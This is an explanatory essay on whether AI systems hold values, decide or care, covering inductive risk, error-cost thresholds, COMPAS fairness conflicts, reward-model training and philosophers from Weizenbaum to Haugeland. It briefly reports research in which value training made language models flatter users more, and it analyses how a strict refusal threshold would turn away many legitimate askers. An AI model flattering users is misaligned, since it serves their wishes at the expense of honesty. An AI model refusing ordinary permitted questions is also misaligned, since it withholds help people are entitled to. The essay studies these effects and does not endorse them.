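# Whether AI systems can decide without values, and what it means for an AI not to care about human welfare

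## What "decide", "value" and "care" mean when said of a machine

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help determine who gets a loan, a job interview or extra medical attention, and people disagree about whether values influence what these systems do. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 40% of people thought that algorithmic decisions could be free of human bias, while 58% thought that computer programs would always reflect it. A second dispute is about whether more capable systems could care about human welfare, and how much it would matter if they did not. People in both disputes often misunderstand each other because "decide", "value" and "care" each have several meanings, and a machine can do these things in one sense but not in another.

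Software that ranks patients shows how this happens. Many American health systems run programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use prediction software to find the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product. It takes in a year of a patient's insurance claims, ignores race, and produces a score that forecasts the cost of the patient's care in the following year.

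People can correctly say that this software has no values or that it is full of them, depending on whether they mean attitudes it holds or judgments people made when they designed it. The software does arithmetic on bills and diagnoses. It bears no grudge against anyone, as a prejudiced clerk might, and no patient's recovery matters to it. But its makers had to choose what it should predict, and they chose total cost when they could have chosen, say, the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. That choice affects who is rated most in need. Under the cost target, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

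### Language models, agents and training

The patient-ranking program does one job, but most of the current argument is about language models, which take in text and produce text. They are the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The network learns its abilities from examples rather than having them written in by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that when the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it performs better.

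In the first and largest stage of training, a network learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, across an enormous quantity of text. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain the scope of the European Union's AI law, class this as self-supervised learning because the data supply the right answers and no person has to label them. A network that predicts human writing well has absorbed a great deal about what people praise and condemn, although this stage trains it only to predict text.

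Developers then train the model further to turn it into an assistant. They may give it good answers to imitate. They may also collect comparisons, in which a person or another AI picks the better of two answers, and adjust the weights so that answers like the preferred one become more likely. Some developers use the comparisons to train a separate reward model, which scores the language model's answers. The language model then learns from these scores by trial and error, without example answers to copy, in a process called reinforcement learning.

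*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on such training. The researchers pooled four existing collections of comparisons and had a language model list the values that each answer expressed. From these they built training sets for 15 values, including honesty, empathy, humour and deception. Where the original raters had rejected the answer that expressed the target value, the researchers swapped the labels so that training always rewarded that value. They then trained eight freely downloadable models on each set. The models expressed the target values more often, but training for one value also brought out related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Training for any of the 15 made the models' language more human-like, with more validation and flattery of the user. Developers can therefore push a model's behaviour in a chosen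 direction, but they can't adjust each trait separately.

An AI agent is a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight. Usually, a language model receives a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes out an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as new text. This repeats until the task ends. An agent can therefore delete a file, while a chatbot can only recommend deleting it. Calling a system an "agent" in this technical sense doesn't imply that it has a will or bears responsibility. The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), mostly avoids the word because she worries that human-sounding terms hide the ethical questions.

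### Four senses of "values"

People who say that an AI has values may mean **the judgments that its designers built in**. Susienka gives the example of a bank that may care less about judging every applicant correctly than about avoiding bad loans, and so accepts a credit model that turns away many people who would have repaid. That judgment about which mistakes are tolerable makes the model value-laden, meaning that its output depends on somebody's view of what is good, important or acceptable. "Built in" is a loose phrase, and some scholars reject it. Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, hold that values are things that people consider important, that code cannot contain them, and that people attribute values to a system because of its effects on things they care about. They dispute where the values are, but agree that human purposes shape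 the result.

"Values" can also mean a system's **objective**, the quantity it is built or trained to increase or reduce. The European Commission distinguishes a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind. In the patient-ranking case, the objective was to forecast cost accurately, while the purpose was to find people whom extra care would help. An objective, such as an accurate cost forecast, need not be anything people would call a value in conversation.

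In a third usage, common in research on language models, "values" means **preferences shown in choices**. Researchers give a model many dilemmas, record its choices, and work out what ranking of values such as honesty, privacy and safety would fit them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) notes that researchers typically infer a model's values from its observable behaviour because they have no direct access to them. Arora and colleagues define AI values as behavioural traits that a model can express in text, and add that AI systems lack human-like agency and beliefs. A model's stated priorities are a poor guide to the ranking inferred from its choices. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared the two rankings in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found a slight negative correlation for both models.

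In the last sense, **valuing is an attitude of the system itself**. The system treats something as worth pursuing or protecting, and endorses doing so. This is what people ordinarily mean when they say a friend values loyalty.

These meanings are easy to confuse. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) starts from the idea that values rank options and motivate choices. It argues that AI involves values because an AI makes decisions, and decisions assume a ranking. The patient-ranking software certainly ranks, but it is much less clear whether anything motivates it. Someone who uses "value" to mean an attitude will want to know that before accepting the argument.

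Five positions on machine values and machine care dominate the debate, and they take different sides on the four senses.

| Position | Designers' judgments | Objective | Preferences shown in choices | Valuing as an attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision system contains someone's values | Affirms | Affirms, as something that people chose | Takes no side | Takes no side |
| Machines calculate but do not value anything | Can accept | Can accept | Accepts the pattern, denies that anything matters to the machine | Denies |
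| An AI can have goals of its own and be indifferent to people | Can accept | Affirms, and adds that the goals a system ends up with may differ from it | Affirms | Does not need it |
| High intelligence brings moral concern with it | Takes no side | Denies that an objective indifferent to others would survive high intelligence | Expects them to come to favour others | Affirms, for a sufficiently intelligent system |
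| Care is a way of functioning that a machine could have | Takes no side | Holds that an objective alone is too little for care | Treats them as partial evidence | Affirms as possible, without requiring feeling |

Someone can consistently believe both that every AI system reflects its makers' judgments and that no machine values anything. It is harder to reconcile the opposing views on whether a machine can itself value something, and whether a very intelligent system could keep an objective that ignores other beings.

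### Two senses of "decide"

In its thin sense, a decision is the selection of one option over others by any process, including a calculation. Writers on law and policy often use the word this way. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) applies it to any output of a computational procedure. The European Commission adds the condition that no human intervenes between the output and its effect, and says that a recommendation becomes a decision once it is applied automatically. By that test, the same calculation can produce either. In the health system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the software calculated every patient's score in the same way. A score above the 97th percentile automatically marked the patient for enrolment, which comes close to a decision, while a score above the 55th percentile sent the patient's details to a doctor to consider,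 which is a recommendation.

A decision in the thick sense is a selection made by judgment, for reasons that matter to the one who decides. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum drew a similar distinction, accepting that computers decide but denying that they choose. Susienka has the thick sense in mind when she argues that a person facing life in prison, or the refusal of a life-saving treatment, is owed a decision by someone who appreciates what is at stake in that particular life. She thinks this is true even if a machine would reach the same verdict as human experts. Joris Graff's doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), reaches the related conclusion that neither current AI systems nor any in the foreseeable future have moral reasons, because they do not share the human "form of life". Graff still thinks that systems which respond suitably to morally relevant facts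 may be feasible in limited domains.

A person included in the process may still decide only thinly. An official without the time, context or skill to review a case may rubber-stamp the computer's output, a danger that *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* also raises.

### Wanting, valuing and caring

To want something is to be inclined to pursue it, and a smoker can want a cigarette while wishing they didn't. Valuing something means also endorsing that want. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values roughly as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental", meaning that they are more than a means to something else.

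Caring is a lasting concern for something for its own sake. It guides what one notices and does, and when one changes one's goals. Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) emphasize noticing, since what people care about draws their attention and gets them to act. For example, a parent who cares about a child notices a cough from the next room. Philosophers have rival theories of what valuing and caring are, and whether a machine could do either depends a good deal on which theory is right.

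Caring about a person can mean caring about their welfare or their preferences, and the two often diverge. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for them. A preference is what they want or would choose. A patient may want a nurse to stop calling even though the calls make them much better off, and a chatbot's user may want to hear that a bad business plan is brilliant. A system that reliably gives people what they ask for serves their preferences but may not serve their welfare.

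### Three senses of "it does not care"

The complaint that machines do not care is old. *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's 1979 line that "computers don't give a damn". AI companies now use the word "care" to describe what they hope for in their systems. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’* (2026), Anthropic's constitution, a document published in January 2026 that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, refers to genuine care and attention to users' wellbeing. The claim that a machine "does not care" can mean three different things.

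It can mean that the machine **feels nothing**: nothing pleases or distresses it, whatever it does for people.

Not caring can also mean that **human welfare has no weight** in what the machine does. Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of a warehouse and scores it on the number of parcels shipped. If the workers' health makes no difference to any of the agent's plans, the agent does not care about them in this sense, whether or not it feels anything.

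It can also mean that **human welfare has weight only as a means**. Suppose the warehouse agent schedules generous rest breaks because tired workers ship fewer parcels. The workers' health affects its plans only while rest improves output, so the breaks disappear when a new conveyor belt makes tiredness irrelevant to output. Both versions of the agent are indifferent to the workers, in that they give their welfare no weight except as a means or an obstacle, but neither is hostile.

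People too can give weight to someone's welfare without feeling anything, or have feelings without giving it weight. A doctor at the end of a double shift may feel nothing for a patient and still change the treatment for the patient's sake. A swindler may feel strong emotions and follow the victim's moods closely, yet consider the victim's welfare only as far as it helps him get the money. The patient-ranking software presumably feels nothing, and it uses illness only to predict bills. If someone never sees a doctor about an illness, it doesn't appear in the insurance claims and so doesn't raise the score.

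## The view that every decision system contains someone's values

The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically marked patients for extra care once their score passed the 97th percentile. No fact about the patients makes that the right threshold. A lower one would catch more people who are about to fall seriously ill, but it would also use nurses' time on people who would have been fine without the extra care. Somebody had to decide how many mistakes of each kind to accept. People who hold that every decision system contains someone's values think that any system that acts on uncertain evidence depends on a choice like this.

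Their main argument comes from the philosophy of science. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that ethical judgments are part of scientific work itself because scientists make them when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so the scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want a great deal of evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but needs much less to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner found the usual arguments, that scientists choose which problems to study and that they have biases, too weak. An opponent can reply that choosing a problem comes before the science starts, and that a good scientist tries to keep bias out.

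Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Johnson extends the argument to machine learning. A program that tells human shapes from other shapes could be good enough to switch on office lights if it were right 70% of the time, but in a self-driving car it would have to be nearly perfect. She argues that, even in principle, a superhuman engineer free of the commercial pressure real engineers face could not build a value-free system that affects people's lives. She leaves aside imaginary programs that run on made-up data and affect nobody.

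### How the costs of errors set a threshold

Suppose a program estimates the probability p that a patient has a disease, and a clinic refers the patient to a specialist if p is high enough. The clinic can err by referring a healthy patient (a false positive, with cost C_FP) or by failing to refer a sick one (a false negative, with cost C_FN). Besides money, Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, counts wasted time and the severity of an illness as costs.

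To keep things simple, let a correct decision cost nothing. Referring the patient is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of referring is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of not referring is p × C_FN. Referring is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and rearranging this gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the clinic thinks missing the disease is nine times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If it thinks the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. A patient with a 30% chance of having the disease gets a referral under the first policy but not the second. Two clinics using the same program could therefore agree on the 30% and still treat this patient differently, because they disagree about how bad the errors are. Only the ratio matters, so rating the errors 10 and 90 would give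 the same threshold as rating them 1 and 9.

The calculation also works backwards, from a threshold to the relative harms that would justify it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. According to *Early-Stage Ovarian Malignancy Score versus Risk of Malignancy Indices*, referring women to a cancer specialist at a 10% risk means accepting up to nine false positives for each true positive, and the threshold used in practice depends largely on the individual physician. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* reports how a model for sending heart patients straight to an invasive examination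 performs at several thresholds between 5% and 30%. At 5%, missing one patient counts as being as bad as 19 needless referrals, and at 30%, as bad as a little more than two.

An engineer who tries to make a program right as often as possible is still making a value judgement, because maximising accuracy assumes that a missed disease and a needless referral are equally bad. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximise accuracy, and that the resulting programs implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. This can go badly wrong when the condition is rare. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, a program that declares everybody healthy is 99% accurate but misses every patient who has it.

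Elkan's example of credit card fraud shows how far the right threshold can be from 0.5. A bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer, which costs the bank $20, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 40%, but it should refuse a $1,000 payment at about 4%. So it can be sensible to refuse a large payment that is very probably legitimate. These figures include the customer's annoyance only to the extent that it affects the bank. A customer stranded at a petrol station might put the cost of a refusal much higher than $20.

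An engineer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 may never have compared the two errors, so the setting isn't evidence of what anyone was thinking. The same is often true of statistical significance, the standard a result has to meet before scientists treat it as more than chance. Douglas observes in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists usually take the level from the tradition of their field or from a software package. Rudner analysed what accepting a hypothesis involves, and left it to psychology and sociology to find out what scientists actually do. The phrase "someone's values" is therefore a little misleading, because a system's output can depend on a judgment about which errors are acceptable even if no one consciously made that judgment. In that case, the formula shows only what a person would have to believe to defend the result.

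### Can a program stop at the probability?

The most natural objection is that the program only has to supply the 30% probability, and the values belong to whoever decides what to do about it. Rudner expected this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is 30%, and could be wrong about that too.

This is probably the weakest part of his argument. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that being 30% confident of something is a state of belief, and that a person can be in that state without accepting a further hypothesis. A later philosopher, John Norton, denies in *Epistemic Virtues* that Rudner's paper establishes its conclusion. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also agrees with the criticism of Rudner, but defends a similar conclusion for scientists who advise governments,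 partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

Much of this dispute matters less for machines, and Rudner's argument seems to fit automated decisions better than the laboratory science he had in mind. Henschen's *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk* lists the argument's first premise as the claim that scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses. Jeffrey denied this. But whatever is true of scientists, a program that automatically refers every patient above 10% does something very like accepting a hypothesis. Johnson grants, for the sake of argument, that merely assigning probabilities could be free of values, but points out that most machine learning programs go further and classify people, so the concession would cover very few of them.

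The probability itself may also depend on such judgments. Douglas argues that inductive risk arises at every stage of research, and her best example is a set of microscope slides. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin, a pollutant, and American regulators relied on it to set limits. Pathologists examined the female rats' livers for tumours. Another pathologist re-examined the same slides for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three examinations produced different tumour counts, and the seven pathologists in the last group settled their own disagreements by voting.

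If a pathologist counts every borderline growth as harmless, dioxin will look safer than it may be, and weak rules could harm the public. Counting every borderline growth as cancer may lead to rules that impose needless costs on industry. Hiding which rats received dioxin would normally help, because the pathologist would not know which way an error would push the result. It did not fully work here because livers from the two higher dose groups showed visible signs of poisoning. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

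Machine learning systems often learn from labels like these. An image classifier trained on these slides would produce probabilities that depend on which pathologists supplied the labels and how they treated borderline cases. A user who saw only "30%" could not know that.

Douglas argues that values have a place in deciding how much evidence is enough, because that decision has to take account of what happens if it is wrong. But values cannot serve as evidence, so scientists and engineers still may not believe whatever suits them. For example, the fact that a tumour would be expensive for the paper industry is no reason to think that it is absent.

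Johnson's second argument would apply even to a program that only reported probabilities. Any finite set of data fits many generalisations, so a learning system needs a further rule for choosing among them, such as a preference for simple models. Johnson, drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, argues that the choice of rule often depends on social aims or brings in social assumptions, against defenders of value-free science, who say that such rules only serve the search for truth. Johnson's example is Ambien, a sleeping pill that American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had not allowed for differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should, and many women still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to impair their driving.

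The example is less decisive than the argument about thresholds. A defender of value-free science can say that the single dose was a mistake about women's bodies, and that better science corrected it without help from ethics. Johnson could answer that treating men as the standard case made the simpler model look good enough for two decades. That seems right, but it relies on the argument from inductive risk, since whether a model is good enough depends on how much its errors matter and to whom.

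### Predicting who will reoffend

Courts across the United States use software to estimate whether defendants will commit further crimes. The best-known product, COMPAS, was made by a company formerly called Northpointe and gives judges a risk score that they can consult when they set bail, pass sentence or grant parole. Johnson and another philosopher, Justin Biddle, have both used such software as an example to show where human judgments enter a machine learning system.

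The designers of such a system first need a label, the outcome that the program will learn to predict. They would like to predict crime, but no one has a complete record of who commits crimes, so they can use rearrest as a substitute. Rearrest depends on where the police patrol and whom they stop as well as on what people do, and Johnson reports that it is known to encode bias against Black people. The system's critics face the same problem. When the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS in 2016, it also checked the scores against rearrests over two years.

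A program that learns from past cases projects their patterns onto the future, so if injustice has shaped the records, its predictions will reflect that injustice. The statisticians James Johndrow and Kristian Lum developed a method to remove such a pattern by making the spread of predicted risk the same for Black and white defendants. They chose this standard partly because they did not trust rearrest as a measure of crime, and they said it was ultimately for "policymakers and ethicists" to evaluate. The same method would be hard to defend for men and women, because women commit fewer crimes overall. But a program that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. ProPublica found that women were 19.4% more likely than men to get a higher score, controlling for the same factors. There is no general rule for which differences between groups a program should keep and which it should remove.

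Using the score also requires a trade-off between errors. If a judge uses it to decide whether to detain someone before trial, a false positive jails a person who would have done no harm, and a false negative releases a person who goes on to commit a crime. A judge who thinks the first mistake is four times as bad as the second should detain people only when the risk is above 80%, while one who thinks the reverse should detain them above 20%. ProPublica looked at more than 7,000 uses of COMPAS and found that it wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Johnson adds that a wrong label may do more damage to a Black defendant, given how the American criminal justice system already treats Black people, so even equal error rates might not spread the harm equally.

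Making the system fair to both groups requires choosing a definition of fairness, because several reasonable definitions conflict. One, calibration, requires that a given score mean the same chance of reoffending in each group. Another requires that people who won't reoffend be equally likely to get a high score whichever group they belong to. A third requires that people who will reoffend be equally likely to get a low score whichever group they belong to. An invented example with 100 people in each group shows the conflict.

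| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| People with a high score | 80, of whom 48 reoffend (60%) | 20, of whom 12 reoffend (60%) |
| People with a low score | 20, of whom 2 reoffend (10%) | 80, of whom 8 reoffend (10%) |
| Non-reoffenders with a high score | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Reoffenders with a low score | 2 of 50 (4%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

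The scores are perfectly calibrated, since in both groups a high score means a 60% chance of reoffending and a low score means a 10% chance. But a harmless person in Group 1 is more than six times as likely to get a high score as a harmless person in Group 2. Mathematicians have proved that no system can satisfy all three definitions at once unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. Someone therefore has to choose which definitions to satisfy, and more data of the same kind won't settle which. The choice also depends on the label. If the police arrest members of Group 1 more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 50 and 20 comes from policing.

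Northpointe's guide for practitioners divides the handling of a case into assessment, interpretation, planning, carrying out the plan and evaluating the results. COMPAS belongs to the first step, so one could argue that the risk of acting wrongly lies with the judge. This defence covers only the choice of threshold. A judge could use the same score to refuse bail or to offer someone help in staying out of trouble, and a false positive is far worse in the first case, so no single threshold could be right for both. But the score already depends on the choice of label and data when the judge receives it. Johnson also cites evidence that risk scores sway judges' rulings, which makes it hard for the designers to disclaim all responsibility for what happens next.

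Supporters of these tools also argue that judges without a score would make more biased decisions. Whether or not they are right, the conflict between definitions of fairness applies to human judges as much as to software. The values in COMPAS are therefore a reason to ask who made the choices and whether they can defend them, but not by themselves a reason to get rid of it. Rudner thought that objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgments they were making. Johnson wants outside bodies, such as the review boards that oversee medical research, to examine algorithms in a similar way.

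### How values enter a language model's objective

A chatbot has to handle far too many situations for anyone to set a threshold for each. Its developers can instead train a reward model, which gives each answer a number, r. The usual formula connects these numbers to the choices that people made between pairs of answers:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a probability. If two answers, A and B, have the same reward, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. As A's reward rises above B's, the probability that people prefer A gets closer to 1. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

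Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job and open a restaurant. Answer A is encouraging, answer B focuses on how many restaurants fail, and 60% of the raters prefer A. The reward model fits these ratings best when sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6. The gap between the two rewards is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The developers now train the language model to get as much reward as possible. Since A always earns more than B, a model that fully maximises reward gives answer A every time. It would do the same if 51% of the raters had preferred A, or 99%, so the 40% who preferred the warning have no effect on its answer. The gap between the two rewards still reflects how divided the raters were, but its size makes no difference to a system that simply picks the highest reward.

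The gap also doesn't show why people disagreed. The raters may all have found the answers about equally good and chosen almost at random, or 60% may have strongly wanted encouragement while 40% strongly wanted a warning. The gap is 0.41 in both cases. Always giving A does little harm in the first case, but in the second it overrides a large group of people on something they care about.

In practice, developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, which softens the effect. If the earlier model gave A and B equally often, the odds of A over B after training are e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 1, the model gives A 60% of the time, which happens to match the raters. When β is 0.1, it gives A about 98% of the time. Engineers normally choose β to make training work well, but the choice also affects how often the model gives the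 answer the minority prefers.

Developers also make more obvious value judgments when they decide whom to hire as raters, what to tell them to look for, and what counts as a good answer to a dangerous question. The last decision again involves a threshold. Someone who asks how much of a common painkiller is fatal may be a worried parent or may be planning to harm someone. If the developers think that helping a person who plans harm is 99 times as bad as refusing a worried parent, the model should refuse whenever the chance of a harmful purpose is above 1%, which would mean refusing a great many worried parents.

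Written principles are a second route. Developers can write down how they want the model to behave, in a document such as Anthropic's constitution, then have an AI compare answers by that standard and train on the results. Outsiders can read the principles and argue with them, which they can't easily do with the opinions of thousands of raters. But somebody still has to interpret the words. Johnson and Verdicchio give the example of privacy. Some companies think they respect it if customers have agreed to a long policy, often without reading it, while many activists consider this a sham. A principle of respecting privacy doesn't settle which of them is right. The AI that compares the answers will in effect apply one interpretation, whether or not the developers thought about it.

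### Can code contain values?

So far, "contains" has meant only that a system's output depends on judgments about what is good or acceptable. Some philosophers of technology mean more. Ibo van de Poel holds that designers can embed a value in a system by designing it to serve that value. He distinguishes embedded values from realised ones, which the system achieves in use. Michael Klenk explains embedded values by what an object makes easy for its users. For example, the shape of a knife's handle makes the knife easy to grip.

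Johnson and Verdicchio think this is a mistake. A handle makes a knife easy to hold only for someone with a hand, so the property belongs to the knife and the user together. They make the same point about software with Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker's study of an advertisement for careers in science and technology, whose wording was neutral between men and women. The social network that ran it auctioned each chance to show an advertisement. Advertisers compete hard to reach young women, so showing it to them cost more, and fewer women than men saw it. The outcome came from the code, no line of which favoured men, together with the other advertisers' bids and the shopping habits they expected women to have.

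Johnson and Verdicchio also discuss the Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system. On van de Poel's account, its designers embedded the value of defending Israeli lives in it. Johnson and Verdicchio ask what happens to that value when Hamas changes tactics and its missiles get through. The code is the same, so it would be odd to say that it no longer contains the value.

This second case is less of a problem for van de Poel than they suggest. A lock that burglars have learned to pick was still made to keep people out, and his distinction between embedded and realised values seems designed for such cases. The advertisements are harder for him to explain, because nobody designed the system to show a job to fewer women. They also challenge the broader claim that every system contains someone's values, because it is unclear whose value the result expressed. The best answer is that the network chose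 to allocate advertisements by price and accept whatever pattern followed. That choice was a judgment about what mattered, even if the people who made it were dismayed by the effect on women.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Johnson and Verdicchio trace the code to strategic decisions by the company's board, and the argument from inductive risk depends only on people's judgments shaping what a system does. The number 0.1 in a computer file has nothing to do with illness until a clinic uses it to decide whom to refer. The dispute matters more for what to do when a system causes harm. Someone who thinks the bias is in the code will try to rewrite the code, while Johnson and Verdicchio would also look at the auction and its bidders.

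Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, denies that machines have values of their own, but she does not claim that they are neutral. In *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, a 2024 interview in Issues in Science and Technology, she says that "tools don't have independent values" and that their values are human values. She concludes that people have to develop and govern the technology responsibly. Later in the interview she says that "computers embody our values".

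Her remark is still too simple for systems that learn. In the experiment by Arora and colleagues, training for one value also changed other traits. Human writing and ratings helped produce those traits, but no one may have wanted them. People can be responsible for a model's behaviour even if it doesn't match anything they value, just as owners are responsible when their badly trained dog bites someone.

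The argument also does not show that a machine holds any values itself. The clinic's threshold of 0.1 reflects the view that a missed disease is nine times as bad as a needless referral, but the program need not hold that view or any other. If a receptionist instead compared each patient's test result with the same threshold printed on a card, the card would contain the same value judgment as the software, even though a card cannot hold values.

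## The view that machines calculate but do not value anything

Many philosophers and computer scientists think that a computer cannot hold values, however well it ranks and predicts. They can accept that people's judgments shape everything the computer does, but they deny that anything matters to the computer itself. They give different accounts of what it lacks, and they disagree more than their slogans suggest about whether a future machine could have it.

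### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. If someone typed that their father did not understand them, ELIZA could turn the sentence round and ask them to say more, but it did little else. Yet many users thought it really understood them, as Heylighen (2026) recounts in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, and some asked to talk to it in private. This surprised Weizenbaum, who became one of the best-known critics of his field.

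In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing, according to Just Tech's summary of the book. Deciding, in his view, is a computation, so people can program it. Choosing comes from judgment, which can take in emotions and compare unlike things without first turning them into numbers. For example, a family can weigh a grandmother's safety against her attachment to her house without scoring either.

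In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023), Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these may even be correct. He objects that computers would reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Showing that a sentencing program was right more often than judges would not answer this objection. He also feared that nobody would be responsible for the machine's output, which would leave people no way to challenge it.

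He thought people could fail in the same way, and quoted Hannah Arendt's complaint that the American officials who planned the Vietnam War "did not judge; they calculated".

Part of this argument is out of date. A language model will discuss the grandmother's safety and her attachment to her house although no programmer assigned points to either. It does so by arithmetic, but a brain works by passing electrical signals between cells, and nobody concludes from this that people do not judge. Weizenbaum's point about the basis of a decision is stronger. The grandmother's happiness may affect a program's output without being something the program wants for her. He seems right that this differs from a decision in the thick sense, made for reasons that matter to the one who decides. But his distinction does not explain what a machine would need to have such reasons.

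Pope Francis drew almost the same distinction in his 2024 address to the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies, *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*. He said that a machine makes a "technical choice among several possibilities", using fixed criteria or statistics, while people can also decide, which takes wisdom and a practical evaluation of what is at stake. Weizenbaum used the two words the other way round, saying that computers can decide but not choose. The difference in wording does not affect the argument. Both men wanted people to keep the gravest decisions for themselves, and Francis asked governments to ban weapons that select and kill without human control.

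### A machine with no conscience can still favour someone

Francis told the same audience that algorithms are "neither objective nor neutral". His successor, Leo XIV (2026), combines the same two ideas in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on protecting the human person in the age of AI. He writes in paragraphs 99 and 102 to 104 that machines have no moral conscience and that they are not neutral. These claims can seem contradictory, because it is hard to see how something without moral views could not be neutral.

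Francis mentioned programs that, like COMPAS, predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, and that judges use in deciding whether to let prisoners serve their sentences at home. A prisoner whose ethnic origin raises his score may stay in prison, even though the program has no opinion about any ethnic group. The program lacks a conscience, in the sense that it cannot appreciate that this is wrong. It is still not neutral, because human choices led it to work against some people. In the same way, a law that lets only landowners vote has no conscience but is not neutral.

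The two claims support each other, for a reason that doesn't depend on the popes' theology. A clerk applying an unfair rule may balk when a case is cruel enough, and may tell somebody. A program without a conscience will apply the rule to everyone, so it matters more that the people who wrote the rule got it right.

But Francis also said that AI can adapt to its task and make choices independently of the person who set it, whereas a knife does only what its user does with it. He added that neither the users nor the programmers of advanced AI will fully control whether people use it well. If so, a harmful result is harder to trace to anyone's choice about data or design. People still chose to build and deploy the system, which may be enough to make them responsible, but their choices are less directly connected to the result than in the prisoner's case.

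### Haugeland on giving a damn

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland argued that computers could not understand language because they do not give a damn. One of his examples, which Lancaster University's lecture notes *The Prospects for AI* reproduce, is about a friend whose white rat usually followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled it out, and the passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", which can suggest that someone is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thought that a translator could pick the right one only by appreciating how embarrassing the moment was, and that only a being with a sense of itself that others can damage knows what embarrassment is.

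*Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) describes the four requirements that Haugeland set for understanding language. A system's behaviour must form a consistent pattern, as a chess player's moves do. It must have common sense, so that when it reads that someone left a raincoat in the bathtub "because it was still wet", it knows that "it" refers to the raincoat. It must follow a whole situation, like the reader of a detective story who keeps several suspects in mind. And it must care about who it is.

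Lemelin concedes that language models now appear to meet the first three. ChatGPT gets the raincoat right and can explain why. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who had long studied computers' failures at common sense, accept that language models have passed the field's leading test of it. Current models also translate stories like the one about the rat well, so if Haugeland meant that a machine without a sense of self would choose the wrong German word, he was wrong.

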